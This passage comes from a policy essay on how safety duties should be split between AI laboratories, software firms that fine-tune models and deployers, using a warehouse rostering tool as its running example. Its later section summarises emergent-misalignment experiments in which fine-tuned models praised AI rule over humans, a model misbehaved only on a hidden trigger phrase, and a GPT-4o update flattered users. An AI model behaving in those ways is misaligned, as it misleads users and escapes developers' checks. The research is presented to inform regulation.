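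Suppose r = 2, c₀ = c₁ = 1, and δ is fixed at one half, although Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over it. Each firm then earns 1 for every unit of final safety. The downstream firm moves last, so solving the game starts with its choice. It adds safety until the next bit costs as much as it earns, which happens when it has added 0.5. The developer can predict this, and its own best investment is also 0.5. Without any rule, final safety is 1.0 and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 after costs.

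Suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 0.8, which is below the 1.0 that the market already delivers. The developer now knows that the downstream firm must reach 0.8 by itself if necessary, so it invests nothing and earns 0.80 instead of 0.75. The downstream firm pays 0.8² = 0.64 to comply and keeps 0.16, which is still better than walking away. The rule therefore reduces safety from 1.0 to 0.8.

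If the floors are instead 1 for the developer and 2 for the downstream firm, each firm adds one unit, safety reaches 2, and each earns 2 − 1 = 1.0. The table shows two more cases, calculated with the same formulas.

| Rule | Developer's safety level (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.8 on downstream firm only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
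| Floor of 2 on downstream firm only | 0.59 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 0 |
| Floor of 1 on developer only | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Floors of 1 on developer and 2 on downstream firm | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A high safety floor on the downstream firm alone also brings safety to 2. The developer then contributes only enough to keep that firm in the deal, and the firm earns nothing. In the full game, a downstream firm that expected this would bargain for a larger share of the revenue if it had the power to.

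Both firms earn more under the two floors than with no rule, but they can't reach those levels through a voluntary agreement because the developer has to go first. Once it has delivered a safety level of 1, the downstream firm earns 1.25 if it adds 0.5, but only 1.0 if it adds the 1 it promised. The developer expects the smaller addition, which would leave it with 0.50, so it never makes the investment. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device because it makes each firm's promise believable. They suggest this may help explain why some AI companies openly call for regulation.

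Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get some share of the revenue, some floor just below the unregulated safety level lowers safety. The range of harmful floors widens with the developer's share. In the worked example, where the developer gets half the revenue, floors between 0.75 and 1 lower safety. If the developer got one fifth, only floors between 0.9 and 1 would do so.

Laufer and colleagues also study a version in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and solve 49,686 such games by computer. Weak floors backfired there too when they fell mainly on the downstream firm. In a set of games that varied how the costs of safety and performance interact, a developer with no floor of its own invested in performance and left safety to its customer. In another example, with one developer and three downstream firms, a floor of 1.2 on the downstream firms alone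 made two of the three products less safe than they were with no rule. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the developer avoided this.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is hidden information. It assumes that the downstream firm and the regulator both know exactly how safe the developer's product is. Suppose the safety floors are 1 for the developer and 2 for the finished product, but the developer supplies 0.5 and reports 1. The downstream firm adds one unit, believes it has reached 2, and sells a product at 1.5. Both firms appear to comply. How well a floor on the developer works therefore depends on the quality of the tests behind it and on the downstream firm's access to the results. A single firm may find it hard to run such tests on someone else's model.

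The model also assumes that nobody downstream can lower the product's safety below the level supplied, but fine-tuning can do this. It leaves out the deployer, here the warehouse company, which could spoil a good product by removing the supervisor's check. It also leaves out the pickers, because the payoffs include only the firms' revenue and costs. Finally, the model assumes that firms always obey a floor they can afford.

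The backfiring result also assumes that firms supply safety because customers pay for it. A floor lowers safety only if it is below the level firms would have supplied anyway. Customers may well pay for a product that rarely crashes, but they may pay much less for a roster that protects pickers' backs, because the pickers are not the ones buying it. If the market supplies almost none of that protection, a weak floor can't reduce it much.

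Given those limits, the economic model is best read as a warning about one way a safety rule could backfire. From December 2027 the EU will require the software firm to meet a full set of duties for the rostering assistant, while a laboratory whose AI model carries no systemic risk will mostly have to provide documentation. For hazards such as short rests, this is close to a minimum safety standard for the downstream firm alone. Nobody knows how much safety the two firms would supply without that standard, so the economic model can't show whether the EU's rules will backfire. It does give a reason to add a duty on the laboratory, even a modest one.

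### Three options for firms that modify models

A modifier can undo work that the law required of the developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out three ways to deal with this. In the paper, a "downstream developer" is any firm that fine-tunes another firm's model or adds outside tools to it, which includes modifiers and some integrators.

A modifier can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. They also cite work on techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most of these raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. This is a serious problem for the European Commission's test, which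 depends on whether a modifier has used a third of the original computation, because a modifier could transform a model with far less. However, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to show that the modification caused the harm.

One option is to regulate the modifiers. An inspector could then act against the firm that created the risk, and honest modifiers would know what was required of them. But there are thousands of modifiers, from individuals to multinational corporations. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI models alone grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. The cost would fall hardest on small firms, and some might ignore the rules. Many modifiers would not have enough access to the underlying model to know what their changes had broken.

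Another option is to make developers guard against what modifiers may do. They could check who their customers are, restrict some kinds of fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin in their own assessments for later improvements. Many already do some of this. The main drawback is that the regulator would have no direct power over a modifier that evaded the controls. A developer could set up a subsidiary to do training that the law barred the parent company from doing. Developers might also ban modification altogether or store customers' conversations for long periods to monitor them.

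The remaining option is to clarify how negligence law applies or publish voluntary guidance, without passing new rules on modification. This is cheap and can be quick, and it lets regulators try out a requirement before making it compulsory. But an injured person would still have to prove carelessness without being able to see inside the system, and busy small firms may not read the guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance first, then duties on developers to consider likely modifications, and duties on modifiers only if evidence of harm accumulates. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had either knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had other reason to believe that its change could create unacceptable risk. It would have to register and then show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had controlled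 it.

The software firm that fine-tunes a model on five years of old rosters would almost certainly escape these duties. It has not deliberately changed the safeguards, and a run of early shifts is not an unacceptable risk in the sense Williams and colleagues intend, which has more to do with weapons and cyberattacks. That is reasonable for their purpose. But the test has a weakness even for severe risks, because it depends on what the modifier knows or has reason to believe. A firm that weakened a safeguard by accident, as in the research they cite, might not know it had done so. Unless the developer has a duty to warn modifiers about such accidents, the test will mostly cover modifiers who meant to cause harm and those who checked whether their changes had weakened a safeguard.

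### Lessons from medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Williams and colleagues also compare AI with other industries in which one firm changes or resells another's product. A company that makes a generic medicine must show that the copy is equivalent to the original. In the EU and the UK, a firm can make a minor change to a licensed medicine by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval in advance for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

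Aviation works in a similar way. A company that wants to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the winglets and their effect on the whole aircraft. If a redesign is extensive enough, the authorities may treat the result as a new aircraft.

Both systems rest on an approval that the original product already has. Most AI models have no such approval, so a modifier would have no official baseline for its version. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this by suggesting re-approval only if models need approval in the first place. Equivalence would also be hard to prove because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks to test, whereas engineers can specify what a wing must withstand. A narrower requirement would work better for the roster tool. The software firm could run the same few hundred test rosters before and after fine-tuning,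 and explain any that got worse.

The following rules for chemicals and food do not depend on prior approval. Under EU rules on explosives precursors, a supplier must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. A model developer could check its customers in the same way, although this would stop malicious customers more readily than careless ones. American law requires makers of food additives to give customers directions for staying within safe limits. In the EU, every food business must know who supplied it and whom it supplied, so that investigators can trace a contaminant in both directions.

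The food rule suits AI supply chains especially well, because firms in them seldom know much beyond their direct suppliers and customers. Each firm would record only those suppliers and customers, and a regulator could join the records. If a model started to break rest limits in December, the regulator could find the other rostering products built on it without any firm having to understand the whole chain. The rule would work less well for models that anybody can download without an account.

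### What a firm can foresee

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause, but only if the harm was foreseeable. This gives AI developers an obvious defence, since nobody wrote or predicted the faulty output. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe the particular accident. The picker's lawyer would say that a scheduling tool might give people too little sleep. The laboratory's lawyer would say that nobody could have foreseen that this model, given this prompt in the second week of December, would select these six people. Abungu argues that excusing a developer because the route to the harm was novel or obscure misplaces responsibility.

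Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, reach a similar position through system safety, an engineering field that looks for the causes of accidents in the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues from the same field that changes to a model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe. Fraser and Suzor propose that lawyers treat the hazard as a set of conditions, including what the system lets people do, where they use it and how the organisation around it works, rather than as a single bad output with one technical cause. Different firms can foresee different parts of that set and take different kinds of care.

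Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, show how harm can be foreseeable even when no engineer could have predicted a chatbot's exact words. Fraser's *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* describes users who became emotionally dependent on these chatbots and acted on their encouragement to harm themselves or others. In more than one case, the provider had marketed the product to people with mental ill-health, made it available to children, and let users pick cruel or possessive characters. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people attribute feelings to even very simple conversational programs, so a sensible person could have seen where these decisions might lead.

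The approach works well for the rosters. A software firm makes a dangerous arrangement if it trains a model on old rosters, tells it to find the fastest team for urgent orders and leaves out a minimum rest period, even if the firm can't predict what will happen on any particular night. The warehouse company makes the arrangement more dangerous if it lets every supervisor mark every order as urgent. The laboratory's part is smaller, but it grows if its own tests had shown that the model breaks numerical limits under pressure.

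Fraser and Suzor's approach is less useful when the arrangement looks ordinary. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* argues that AI systems make unusual errors, some of them unforeseeable, and that this causes many of the difficulties in applying existing law. It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure, which requires developers to track where the elements of their workflows came from. If a model gave heavier work to pickers whose names contained a certain letter, even a thoughtful warehouse manager would have had no reason to check for it. Under Fraser and Suzor's approach, it would still matter whether anyone was watching who lifted what, but that would not make this particular bias foreseeable.

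*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) objects that people can't predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and that the parties that could learn to predict it, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. A liability test based on what a firm foresaw makes this worse, because every experiment the firm runs adds to what it can later be blamed for. A test based on what the firm *ought* to have foreseen is better, but a court must then decide how much research was reasonable. The simplest solution is to require the research itself, because a laboratory that must test for broken numerical limits gains nothing by staying ignorant of them.

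### Four principles and the component supplier

Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties under the EU AI Act. Under the control principle, a firm's responsibility grows with its power over how a system is designed or works. The foreseeability principle places a duty on whoever can reasonably anticipate the harm. The benefit principle follows the idea that the polluter pays, so a bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should spend some of the saving on oversight. The capability principle takes account of a firm's expertise, resources and technical access. A small firm that fine-tunes a model for a narrow use might only have to record the model's limits and test that use, while the original developer would fix any basic faults.

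Accuracy is an easy duty to divide under the principles. In Teichmann's example, the provider trains a reliable model and discloses its limits, the integrator tests it for the particular application, and the deployer monitors it in use. When it is unclear whether the fine-tuner or the original provider should fix a fault, Teichmann would ask who controls that part of the model and who can correct it.

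That advice fails when the two answers differ. Once the software firm has fine-tuned the model on its own computers, it controls the version that the warehouse uses, but only the laboratory may have the skill to find out why the model has started to favour certain names. All three firms profit, so benefit is a good reason to make them all contribute but a poor guide to who should do what. The Australian test of capacity to influence and control avoids some of this trouble because it depends only on how much each firm can do and doesn't require a choice between them.

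Product liability law has dealt with similar questions about responsibility, and it usually doesn't hold a component's maker liable if the component isn't defective. In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, Botero Arcila (2025) uses this law to decide when AI developers should be liable. She proposes that courts consider the firms' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, and the setting in which the system operates. Courts would also consider whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use and how much each firm was involved in the outcome.

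On those factors, a laboratory that only sold access to a general model would have a fair defence against the injured picker. Its defence would be much weaker if its engineers had helped the software firm to write the rostering prompt. Suppliers therefore have a legal incentive not to advise customers on their designs, even though the customers may need the advice. A statutory duty to cooperate would help, since a firm could not then reduce its liability just by staying uninvolved.

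In a report for Mozilla quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Botero Arcila adds that accidents often follow several mistakes, and that opaque systems make these hard to identify. Under the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to ease this difficulty, a court could have presumed that a firm's breach of the AI Act caused the harm. Teichmann relies on the proposal to connect the Act's duties with compensation, but the European Commission had already withdrawn it (Mozilla, 2025), leaving claimants with 27 national systems.

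The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. It is less certain whether the directive applies to the laboratory. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* reports an industry lobbyist's objection that the features of AI models depend on how people use them. Companies might also argue that a model's harmful output is only information. But a court could treat the model as a "related service" that a product needs to work, as a navigation system needs traffic data. The comparison seems to fit a rostering tool, which could not write a roster if the laboratory switched off its model.

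### The industry's case for role-specific duties

BSA, a trade association for software companies, makes the most direct case against giving several firms the same duty. Its 2026 position paper, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, argues that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company" because each company generally knows its own stage of the chain and lacks direct insight into the others. BSA concludes that a duty over things outside a firm's control would be unworkable, and that consumers are better off when the best-placed company has the duty. As a precedent, it cites privacy law, which separates the controller, who decides how and why to use personal data, from the processor, who follows the controller's instructions.

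Such a rule would require less of BSA's members, but BSA's account of who knows what is broadly right and fits most of the academic work. A laboratory cannot, for example, inspect a customer's warehouse. However, BSA treats each firm's knowledge as fixed, when much of it depends on what the law requires firms to ask and tell each other. A laboratory that never asks how customers use its models will know little about those uses, and on BSA's reasoning that ignorance would limit its duty. The privacy precedent can also be used both for and against BSA's argument, because AI providers commonly call themselves processors.

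Duties that fit each firm's role can also overlap. In the worked example with r = 2, the two firms' combined earnings are highest with a floor of 1 for the developer and 2 for the downstream firm, and in that sense each floor fits its firm's role. But both floors apply to the same product and the same hazard, and neither firm is excused because the other also has a duty. BSA's principle could support that arrangement. It could also support a division that leaves a gap between the two firms' duties where nobody is responsible, and the paper does not say how a legislator should avoid this.

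### Where the arguments conflict

The disagreements are sharpest when a laboratory publishes its model's weights (parameters), so that anyone can download and change them. Suppose the software firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it on its old rosters. The control principle puts the duty on the software firm, because the laboratory can no longer withdraw or repair the copy. Teichmann defends the AI Act's lighter rules for open models on this ground. If the duty instead follows capability, it falls on the laboratory, which had the staff and computers to test the model before release. The laboratory also chose to give up control, and work safety law tends not to let a firm shed a duty through its own arrangements.

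The economic model supports neither side completely. If the laboratory gives its model away and earns nothing from the products built on it, δ is zero. The laboratory then does no safety work on the model, whether or not the software firm faces a rule, so a weak floor on the firm cannot reduce the laboratory's effort. A floor on the laboratory would not help either, because it would add costs without revenue and the laboratory would not release the model. Real laboratories publish models for other reasons, such as reputation or selling related services, and can afford some testing. Still, the calculation shows why a duty that is cheap for a laboratory with paying customers may stop another from releasing its model openly.

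For open models, Williams and colleagues consider many duties on developers impractical, because a laboratory can't monitor or restrict a copy on someone else's computer. This strengthens the case for regulating people who modify the models, which Williams and colleagues would otherwise postpone. But before publishing a model, a laboratory can, for example, fine-tune it to see how easily the safeguards fail and include the results with the download.

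Under the cheapest cost avoider principle, it is wasteful for two firms to guard against the same hazard if one safeguard is enough. But if both are needed, relying on one leaves a gap. A legislator who cannot tell which case applies has to decide which mistake is worse. Duplicating a check on workers' rest periods takes a few lines of code and a moment of a supervisor's time, while a gap may leave a worker with a serious back injury, so duplication is the safer choice. A full technical assessment of a large model takes far more work, and it would make little sense for every warehouse to repeat what the developer has already done.

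Most of these theories assume that duties belong to the firms that make, sell or use the system. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that policy should not require people to own or control an AI system to help manage its risks, so that others with relevant expertise, practical capacity and independence can take part. Its main example is sexual abuse through AI-generated images, but the argument also applies to a warehouse. The pickers control nothing in the chain, so the control principle would give them no role. Yet a union representative with three months of rosters could count who had been lifting the forty-kilogram boxes, and might find the pattern in the names before any of the three firms looked for it.

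## What surveys and experiments show about knowledge and control

Arguments about who should hold a duty usually depend on whether upstream firms know about a hazard and tell the firms downstream, and whether the downstream firms could find and reduce it themselves. Researchers have investigated this for machinery by studying manufacturers and reading coroners' files, and for AI by counting what developers publish and retraining models to check for unintended changes.

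### What machinery makers knew

In *Safety in machinery design and construction*, Elizabeth Bluff of the Australian National University reports a qualitative study of 66 Australian firms that designed and built machinery for customers at home and abroad. She examined whether each firm recognised the hazards of its machines, controlled the risks and supplied safety information, which is close to what the model Act requires of designers and manufacturers.

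"Only a small proportion of firms" recognised hazards comprehensively, relied mainly on controls that make the place safe rather than on careful workers, and provided substantial, good-quality information, according to a passage from the researcher's book quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Time to reassess our approaches to machinery safety* (2015). A firm had to do all three to count, so one that built an excellent guard but wrote a thin manual would have fallen short. The finding therefore means that most firms failed on at least one of the three, and it does not show that most manuals were bad.

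Asked at a public seminar what designers overlook, Bluff said many people think machinery safety is only about moving parts and guards. In the transcript, Safe Work Australia's *Designing Safe Machinery* (2015), she lists other hazards, such as noise, vibration, awkward working positions, controls that are hard to interpret, and falls while climbing to a work area. A firm that overlooks these hazards could test its press thoroughly, share every result, and still leave out the hazard that injures someone.

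The firms learned about safety mostly from designing and building machines and from dealing with other people in that work. They learned relatively little from regulations, Australian or European, or from specialist fields such as ergonomics and safety engineering. What a firm knew also depended on its decision-makers' trade or profession. This is awkward for a law that relies on what a firm "ought reasonably to know", because a court can expect a designer to know the published material on a hazard even if the designer has never read it.

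Knowledge alone was not enough. Bluff found that managers at some firms felt a moral obligation to protect people, but worries about whether the machine would work and sell cancelled it out. Firms that accepted responsibility for safety and saw a legal or economic reason to act tended to do better than the sample as a whole. A crane and hoist manufacturer she interviewed had nearly given up, complaining that "you cannot cover everybody all of the time".

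A study of this kind is good at showing how firms come to miss hazards, because the researcher can follow a decision through a company. It cannot reliably estimate how often this happens across the industry, or establish whether accepting responsibility made firms safer, since well-run firms might both accept responsibility and be safer. It also covers only manufacturers, so it does not show how many customers read the manuals or noticed what was missing from them.

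### How often design contributed to deaths

Driscoll, Harrison and colleagues (2008) used Australia's national database of coroners' cases to find deaths from workplace injuries between July 2000 and June 2002. They judged that the design of the equipment had definitely or probably played a part in 77 of the 210 deaths they identified (37 per cent). In another 29 (14 per cent), the circumstances suggested that it had.

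A later Safe Work Australia study covered deaths between 2006 and 2011 that involved machinery, plant and powered tools. It found that 188 of 523, or 36 per cent, were definitely or possibly related to design, according to ECD Online's *Poorly designed tools responsible for work-related fatalities* (2014). This is close to the percentage Driscoll and colleagues found, but theirs combined "definitely" with "probably". Adding their weaker category raises their share to 106 of 210, or about half. The two percentages therefore cannot show whether design improved between the two periods.

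The later study counted a death as related to design if a coroner's, prosecution or police report noted a design issue, or if an existing solution might have prevented the death. The second condition is broad enough to include deaths involving machines built before the solution was invented, and deaths where the maker offered a better guard but the buyer declined to pay for it. "Related to design" therefore does not mean that the designer broke the law or even knew of the danger.

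Safe Work Australia concluded that solutions already existed for most of the common design problems. For example, seven people in the period died when an elevating work platform crushed them against a roof or beam, while some manufacturers were already fitting a frame that keeps a safe space around the operator, or sensor bars that stop the platform. In cases like these, someone in the industry knew of a solution, but the machine that killed the worker did not have it.

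Deaths are also a small and unusual part of the harm that machines do. Coroners investigate when a worker is crushed, but not when an operator goes partly deaf after twenty years of noise, so the method misses many of the hazards on Bluff's list. It also doesn't count the well-designed machines that killed nobody, and without that count no one can work out how much a bad design raises the risk.

### What a machinery buyer can find and fix

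A death described at the Safe Work Australia seminar shows failures at both ends of the chain. A casual worker at a cardboard-box factory squeezed between two machines, apparently to clear a jam, and a spinning roller caught his clothing. He was trapped for more than 45 minutes and died the next day. The investigations found that the emergency stops were not properly labelled, that nobody had looked for hazards before the plant went into use, and that the company had given too little information, training and supervision. Someone who had cleared a jam before would probably have found the gap by walking around the machine.

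Wes Wilkinson, a consultant engineer on the same panel, described a buyer who did much better. A hardwood mill imported computer-controlled equipment from Europe, which arrived without its risk controls and did not meet the Australian standard. A supervisor was expected to keep the large band saws running true by adjusting them by hand during operation, standing where a saw would hit him if it came off its wheels. The mill moved the adjustment into the control room and kept workers out of any zone where the machinery was live.

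The saw controls cost between $15,000 and $20,000. The mill cost $5,000 or $6,000 an hour to run, and the change saved about fifteen minutes a shift, so the controls paid for themselves in four to eight days. The supplier then adopted them for its equipment worldwide. Wilkinson sells this kind of advice, and one mill with an enterprising owner is weak evidence about the average buyer. But the case shows that a customer can find a hazard, pay to fix it and teach the manufacturer something, if the hazard is visible and the customer hires someone who knows where to look.

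### What AI developers disclose

Nobody has studied AI laboratories as Bluff studied machine makers, so the nearest evidence comes from indexes of what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, covering the resources used to build its main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89 per cent. Companies could then contest their scores.

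The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The averages for the parts that matter most to firms downstream were:

| Subject | Average score | Example of what earned a point |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream mitigations | 75% | Recommended protections for firms that build on the model |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | A list of permitted and prohibited uses |
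| Monitoring after release | 43% | A way for outsiders to report flaws |
| Capabilities | 40% | Test results on what the model does well |
| Risks | 32% | Test results on what can go wrong |
| Impact | 29% | The main products that use the model |
| Usage data | 25% | How much people use the model, and for what |

The companies were much more willing to tell customers what they must not do than what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released enough information for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that the developers of the most advanced models rarely report results from tests of responsible behaviour.

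The low score for usage data suggests that developers know little about how their models are used after deployment, and some admit it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and in what ways. Both still scored well on this subject. Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. Rewarding this candour is fair, but a high score may then reflect an admitted lack of information rather than any knowledge of, for example, warehouses that use the model to plan shifts.

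The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell in 2025, but the 2025 score is not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues rewrote the index that year. They made many indicators stricter, added 55 new ones and kept only nine unchanged. They also compiled the reports themselves for six companies that did not submit one, and those companies scored about half as much as the rest. Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 got lower scores in 2025, which is better evidence of a decline, though their indicators changed too.

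The clearest evidence comes from disclosures that stopped. In 2024 Amazon said that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan text models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it disclosed no versioning protocol for their successors, the Nova models, other than labelling each model with its lifecycle stage. Five other companies had no published protocol either. A software firm whose roster tests all date from last month would want this information, because a new model version could make its test results out of date.

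An index of this kind can show what companies disclose publicly and allows comparisons between them. It cannot distinguish a company that never looked for a hazard from one that found it and did not disclose it. It also leaves out what companies tell customers in confidence, which is how the EU's model documentation is supposed to be shared. One company that declined to take part argued that this sort of public disclosure does not suit firms that sell to other businesses. However, the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses. They may score higher because business customers ask harder questions.

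### What agent makers disclose

Deployers buy systems built on the models, such as AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, including 13 platforms on which businesses build agents to automate their work. Staufer, Feng and colleagues compiled 45 items of information on each agent from public sources and did not test any of the agents.

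Eight of the items concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents were blank. Business platforms had the most missing, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had a safety document that dealt with the agent itself rather than the model inside it. That matters because an agent's hazards come partly from its tools and permissions. For example, a model that gets a rest period wrong can do more damage if it can also message a picker and book her shift.

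The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The second edition found the same imbalance, but comparing the two editions' numbers would mean little because the second covered fewer agents in more depth and chose them differently.

Staufer and colleagues examine HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where a business sets up an agent by filling in templates. They describe the finished agent as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer, neither of which has a full view of the other's part. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model, which comes from OpenAI. These limits are an example of what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. HubSpot says an outside company tested the platform's resistance to hackers, but it does not give the method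 or the results.

The index also records which controls a customer gets. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they act without supervision. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Twelve agents offered no monitoring of use, except that some notified customers when they reached a limit. If the warehouse's agent started to book short rests in December, a manager who could only stop every agent at once might have to accept the bad rosters or do without the agent's rosters entirely.

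A blank in the index means that the researchers found no public information, and some of these companies surely run tests they do not publish. Staufer and colleagues gave each company four weeks to correct its entry. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out small developers and products made for one trade, so the warehouse's rostering assistant would not have qualified. Small firms may disclose less, or they may be easier to reach with questions.

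Surveys of buyers mostly measure enthusiasm. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure does not show whether those companies could tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. A better study would give purchasing managers a product with known faults, along with the documents the seller normally supplies, and count the faults they found.

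### What happens when a firm retrains a model

Several experiments suggest that a modifier may not know what it has changed, although it seems to be in a stronger position than a mere buyer because it chooses the training data and can test the result. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all about programming, in which the model answered a request for code with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

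They then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave answers they classed as misaligned about 20 per cent of the time. Some praised the idea of AI ruling over humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably the fairer figure.

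Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it to teach a security class. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the change, and the unspoken deception in the examples seems to matter. The effect also varied between models and was weak or nearly absent in some smaller ones, so a firm could not safely assume that a result from one model applied to another.

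*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The effect appeared even in very small models, and some of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The paper also notes that experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published had not expected their result. That finding affects what a modifier "ought" to have known. A software firm that caused this effect by fine-tuning a model in 2024 would have had a good defence, but that defence would be much weaker today.

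The researchers in these experiments deliberately used bad training data, which few businesses would do. Ordinary data can cause a different problem. In an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on common, harmless sets of instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, complied with rose from roughly 5 per cent to over 30 per cent. A modifier who did the same would not have appeared careless.

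Five years of rosters fall somewhere between the two. They are genuine records, but they may contain hundreds of early shifts after late ones. No experiment has shown that data like these would make a model worse at anything except rostering. If they did, the damage would depend on the product, because an agent that also writes to staff has many more ways to express a general change in behaviour than an assistant that only fills in a grid.

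### Whether the modifier would notice

The software firm would naturally test its new model on rosters, but the experiments suggest that such tests could miss faults on other subjects. Betley and colleagues' model had changed on subjects that its training did not cover. It still refused most openly harmful requests, so a standard check of refusals could have passed it. In a further experiment, a model misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the request and otherwise seemed normal. A tester who did not know the phrase would almost certainly have missed the fault.

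Even without a hidden phrase, a short test can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose that 6 per cent of answers to off-topic questions are bad, independently of one another. A firm that asked ten such questions would have about a 54 per cent chance (0.94¹⁰) of seeing no bad answer. With fifty questions, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Asking fifty questions is not expensive, but a firm that builds rostering software has to know to ask its model about medicine and politics.

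Developers have better tools. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, that could predict whether a model would show the wider misbehaviour. In some models, this feature became more active before the test questions detected any problem. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

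In these results, a company that modified a model could fix the fault with few resources, but detection worked best with access to the model's internals. A customer who fine-tunes through an API lacks that access, though a firm that downloads an open model has it. The laboratory, however, may never have seen the rosters. If the laboratory had a duty to offer its fine-tuning customers a check that uses its internal access, it would do the detection and the software firm would act on the result.

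The experiments give strong evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed one thing and compared the same model with and without the change. They are much weaker evidence about harm at work, because they measured answers to questions that nobody was relying on, and another model often graded those answers. The models also date from 2023 to 2025. Laboratories may have made newer ones more resistant, but a firm could find out only by testing the version it uses.

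### Machines and models compared

In both industries, upstream firms pass on less information about hazards than the people downstream need. Bluff looked inside companies and found that many had not recognised the hazards at all. The AI indexes assess companies from outside, so they do not show whether a company is unaware of a hazard or withholding information about it. Some of the ignorance is certainly real, since developers say they do not know how customers use their models, and OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

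What a duty can achieve also depends on whether anyone already knows how to prevent the hazard. For most of the common faults in machines, a solution existed but had not been applied to the machine. The missing rest-period rule is the AI equivalent. For such hazards, a law mainly has to make firms pass on and use what others know. But even specialists did not expect broad changes after fine-tuning, so firms would have had no information to pass on until somebody did the experiment. A duty to test matters more for hazards of that kind.

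If the factory cuts a larger opening in a guard, an operator can see the new danger at the opening, but if the software firm retrains its model on rosters, the change may appear somewhere the firm has no reason to look. This weakens the case for letting modifiers check their own work, at least with the ordinary tests of their trade. It does little to weaken a deployer's duty to watch for obvious hazards, since a supervisor can still count the hours between two shifts.

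Harm from machinery has also been recorded in a way that harm from AI has not. Coroners investigated deaths whether or not the manufacturer wanted to discuss them, and researchers could later use the files to study design. The AI indexes count disclosures, so a company could improve its score without preventing any injuries. If a picker hurts her back on her third heavy shift in a row, the accident report will probably record a lifting injury but not the software's role in assigning her the shift.

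## Cases and records of enforcement failure

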